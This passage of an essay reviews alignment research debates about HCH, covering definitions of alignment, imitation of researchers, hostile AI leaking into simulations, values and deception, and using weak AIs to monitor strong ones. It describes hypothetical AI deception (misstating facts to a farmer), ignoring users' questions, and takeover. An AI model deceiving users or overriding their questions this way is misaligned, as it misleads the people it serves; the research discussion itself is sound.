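Hubinger counts a tree as aligned as long as it tries to do what people want, so he calls HCH aligned even though he accepts that it would make honest mistakes. Steiner used the word more strictly. He would call HCH aligned if people could ask it to choose good actions or design a friendly AI and get good results, with no safety measures beyond some verbal advice to the person inside. He worried that a tree asked for a friendly AI might instead design one that maximises something useless, such as how far data can be compressed.

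A tree that worked honestly and produced this design would meet Hubinger's standard but fail Steiner's. Much of the disagreement about HCH comes from the difference between these two standards. Wentworth's argument that HCH is a giant bureaucracy is mostly a reason to expect bad answers from well-meaning people. So is Steiner's point about philosophical luck, at least when the person's aims stay the same. Neither argument directly contradicts Hubinger, but both are good reasons not to follow the tree's advice on something that people can't check or undo.

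Christiano's optimism about HCH depends on combining agents without introducing harmful optimisation, but he had not worked out how to do this. In the discussion of Zhu's FAQ, he called the problem tricky and said he could see why someone might think it was the whole problem. He considered how easily a system could learn to be corrigible a separate question.

Christiano also had doubts about how capable a safe version would be. He considered a variant that maximises a human's evaluation of its answers, where the human can consult the same system. His intuition was that this variant could probably make full use of the underlying AI's abilities, while one that predicts what a human would say probably could not. This complicates Hubinger's argument, because the variant Christiano expected to be more capable relies on human approval, which Hubinger thinks a system could exploit.

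Hubinger responded to this kind of concern by saying that imitation would benefit from general progress in language models, and that people could probably accept a system that cost a fixed number of times more to run. He also thought people should not build an unsafe system just because it was more capable, except perhaps as a last resort to beat a more reckless competitor.

### If the tree would fail, would its designers?

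Kosoy's reply to the worry about attractors also applies to HCH as a whole. If a greatly extended imitation of alignment researchers would fail, the researchers' own work will probably fail too, so anyone who objects to HCH has to explain why the same problem would not cause human researchers to fail.

She listed several ways the two cases might differ. The imitation might work differently from real researchers, especially if it had to divide every problem into small tasks. She thought this difference was big but that designers could avoid it. Accurate imitation might also be harder than building an AI that refers directly to people's values, because imitation doesn't distinguish a person's important features from the rest. An imitator might reproduce a mathematician's writing style but miss the hesitation that makes her recheck a proof. And by the time the imitation was ready, there might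 be little time left to use it, whereas human researchers can start now.

Kosoy later decided that she had underestimated another problem, that a hostile AI could "leak" into the imitation. This could happen if the system has to predict what researchers would write over many years, since a hostile AI might take over during that time and start writing in their place. She expected the danger to grow with both the risk of a takeover and the amount of extra thinking the imitation provided. If the risk were one in a thousand each year, an imitation of ten years of work would include a takeover about 1% of the time, and an imitation of a thousand years about 63%.

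She also proposed a way to make imitation more reliable. The AI would ask a real person whenever plausible theories of what that person would do disagreed, and it would need to ask less and less often. She had so far shown this only in a theoretical model that nobody could feasibly run.

Most of these differences would not affect a tree of perfect copies in sealed simulations. The exception is how the copies work, because Wentworth objected to departures from normal human thinking. Kosoy's long chain of sessions departs from it less than a tree of tiny tasks does, so her argument supports the chain much better than the tree.

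The "42" example points to another difference. A researcher who publishes a bad idea expects others to criticise it, while the root may know that its answer will settle the matter. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that humans, and therefore imitations of them, might not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Being one of a million copies with enormous influence over the world is an extremely unusual circumstance. Kosoy's argument is good evidence about what the tree could work out, but weaker evidence about what its person would do with the result. The argument also offers little reassurance if human research is itself heading for disaster.

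### Three ways to judge HCH

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi thought people often talk past each other about HCH because they ask different questions about it. He distinguished three ways of looking at it.

HCH can be read as a philosophical idea, an attempt to make "enlightened judgment" precise. Shimi borrowed a test from Kosoy, who favours definitions that are simple and match people's intuitions where those intuitions seem reliable. Intuitively, enlightened judgement should draw on many perspectives and should not change without new information. Most people would also expect it to answer the question asked, so "42" looks like a failure, though it might still be an enlightened judgement about what to say.

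Shimi compared HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they knew all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood their own biases. This definition includes the qualities people hope for but gives little idea of how to build something that has them. HCH describes a procedure, so its supporters have to show that the procedure has those qualities. Shimi did not know whether HCH captures what a person would conclude after long reflection.

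Some people treat HCH as **a plan for building something**. They assume it would be aligned and ask how closely they could approximate it, and with how few resources. Somebody building a product would count the answer "42" as a defect, however good the reason for it. Ought's experiment with film reviews fits this approach, and Shimi warned against treating such experiments as evidence about whether HCH is aligned.

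Researchers can also replace the person with a formal component and ask what problems the tree could solve, as in the proof that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, compared HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Logical induction guarantees certain kinds of rationality, and Demski saw no reason to expect HCH to have these guarantees automatically. He suggested that it might have some of them if the person could be relied on to notice any set of bets that was certain to lose them money and could be found with reasonable computing power.

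Steiner quoted a scene from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* that shows how such a model can mislead. Harry plans to find the prime factors of 181,429 by sending a note back in time to himself. If the note he receives contains two numbers with the right product, he will copy them and send them back. Otherwise, he will send back the next pair to try. Only a note with the right answer, 397 and 457, stays unchanged under this rule. But the note he receives says "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME". Frightened, he copies the warning and sends it back.

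The warning is also a fixed point, because reading it makes Harry write it again. His mathematics was correct, but it depended on him following the rule whatever the note said. A theorem about HCH has the same weakness if it depends on people always carrying out their instructions.

### Whose values does the tree have?

Even a tree that does everything its person wants may not do what its users want. The commenter who proposed the "42" example said that everyone's values differ somewhat from the chosen person's, so nobody else should expect HCH to share their own values completely.

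Suppose the person is a biologist who thinks it is wrong to keep hens in cages. A farmer asks the tree how to produce more eggs, and cages would be the cheapest way. If the root says it left out cages because it objects to them, the farmer can look for advice elsewhere, and the tree is still corrigible in Christiano's sense. If the root instead says that cages don't work, it is faithful to the biologist's values but has deceived the farmer.

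In a discussion of accurate imitations, one commenter said that an AI with their sexist uncle's values would still count as aligned, because the uncle was a decent man and an AI doesn't need saintly values to be safe. That standard may be reasonable for avoiding a catastrophe, but it is much too low for a tree that advises a company on whom to promote.

A group would bring in more points of view than one person, but it may not have a clear set of values for the tree to share. A participant in the discussion of Zhu's FAQ doubted that it made sense to call the US government aligned with itself, or to say the same of a person who constantly breaks their own resolutions.

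Another participant replied that even individuals don't have precise values until someone specifies how they should deliberate. The same person might reach somewhat different values by writing than by talking to themselves. This participant expected the differences to shrink as deliberation went on, but thought that a group's values would probably depend more on the path its deliberation took. Since HCH is a way of deliberating, it partly determines its person's values. Comparing its answers with what the person "really" wants therefore requires another way of deliberating, which could be just as open to question.

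Christiano raised a similar worry about society as a whole in an interview with Daniel Filan. He said that if people's views develop in a bad direction, they will be happy with where they ended up, and nobody outside will tell them to try again. But users of HCH keep their original values while the tree deliberates, so they can reject its answer if they understand it and still have the power to refuse.

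### From an ideal to a practical tool

Some researchers now hope to get useful work from methods related to HCH without relying on HCH itself. In 2023, OpenAI was planning to build a roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research. In an online discussion of the plan, a sceptic asked why anyone should think HCH was a good target when human reasoning is so unreliable, even among experts. The sceptic also asked how future historians would explain its success if it worked, and thought AI companies should have to show that their methods were sound before going ahead.

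Christiano said in the same discussion that Jan Leike's approach to the plan at OpenAI did not depend on HCH being good. It depended more on whether teams of weaker AI systems could catch stronger ones that were trying to cause harm. Christiano thought debate and iterated amplification were unlikely to work indefinitely without a major conceptual advance, partly because of obfuscated arguments. But he saw little sign that such arguments would be a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than humans. He also said that dividing up tasks was a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the leading AI companies. A member of OpenAI's team went further, saying there had never been good reason to expect these methods to scale indefinitely.

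Collman and Shah later had a similar argument about debate. In a comment collected in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, Collman said that the main question was probably whether debate could help automate alignment research safely, rather than whether it could work for arbitrarily powerful systems. He feared that before work on debate produced a method that worked, it would produce one that convinced many people and then failed catastrophically. Shah was more optimistic. He usually thought about methods that would work until AI made human researchers obsolete, and he found it plausible that debate could work beyond that point if powerful AI systems eventually took over as judges.

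More modest aims make the "42" problem less likely, because a system that knows only a little more than its users will rarely know anything important enough to justify ignoring their questions. But Collman expected the problem to arise once a system became better than its users at choosing what to ask next, which he suspected could happen quite soon after the system became useful.
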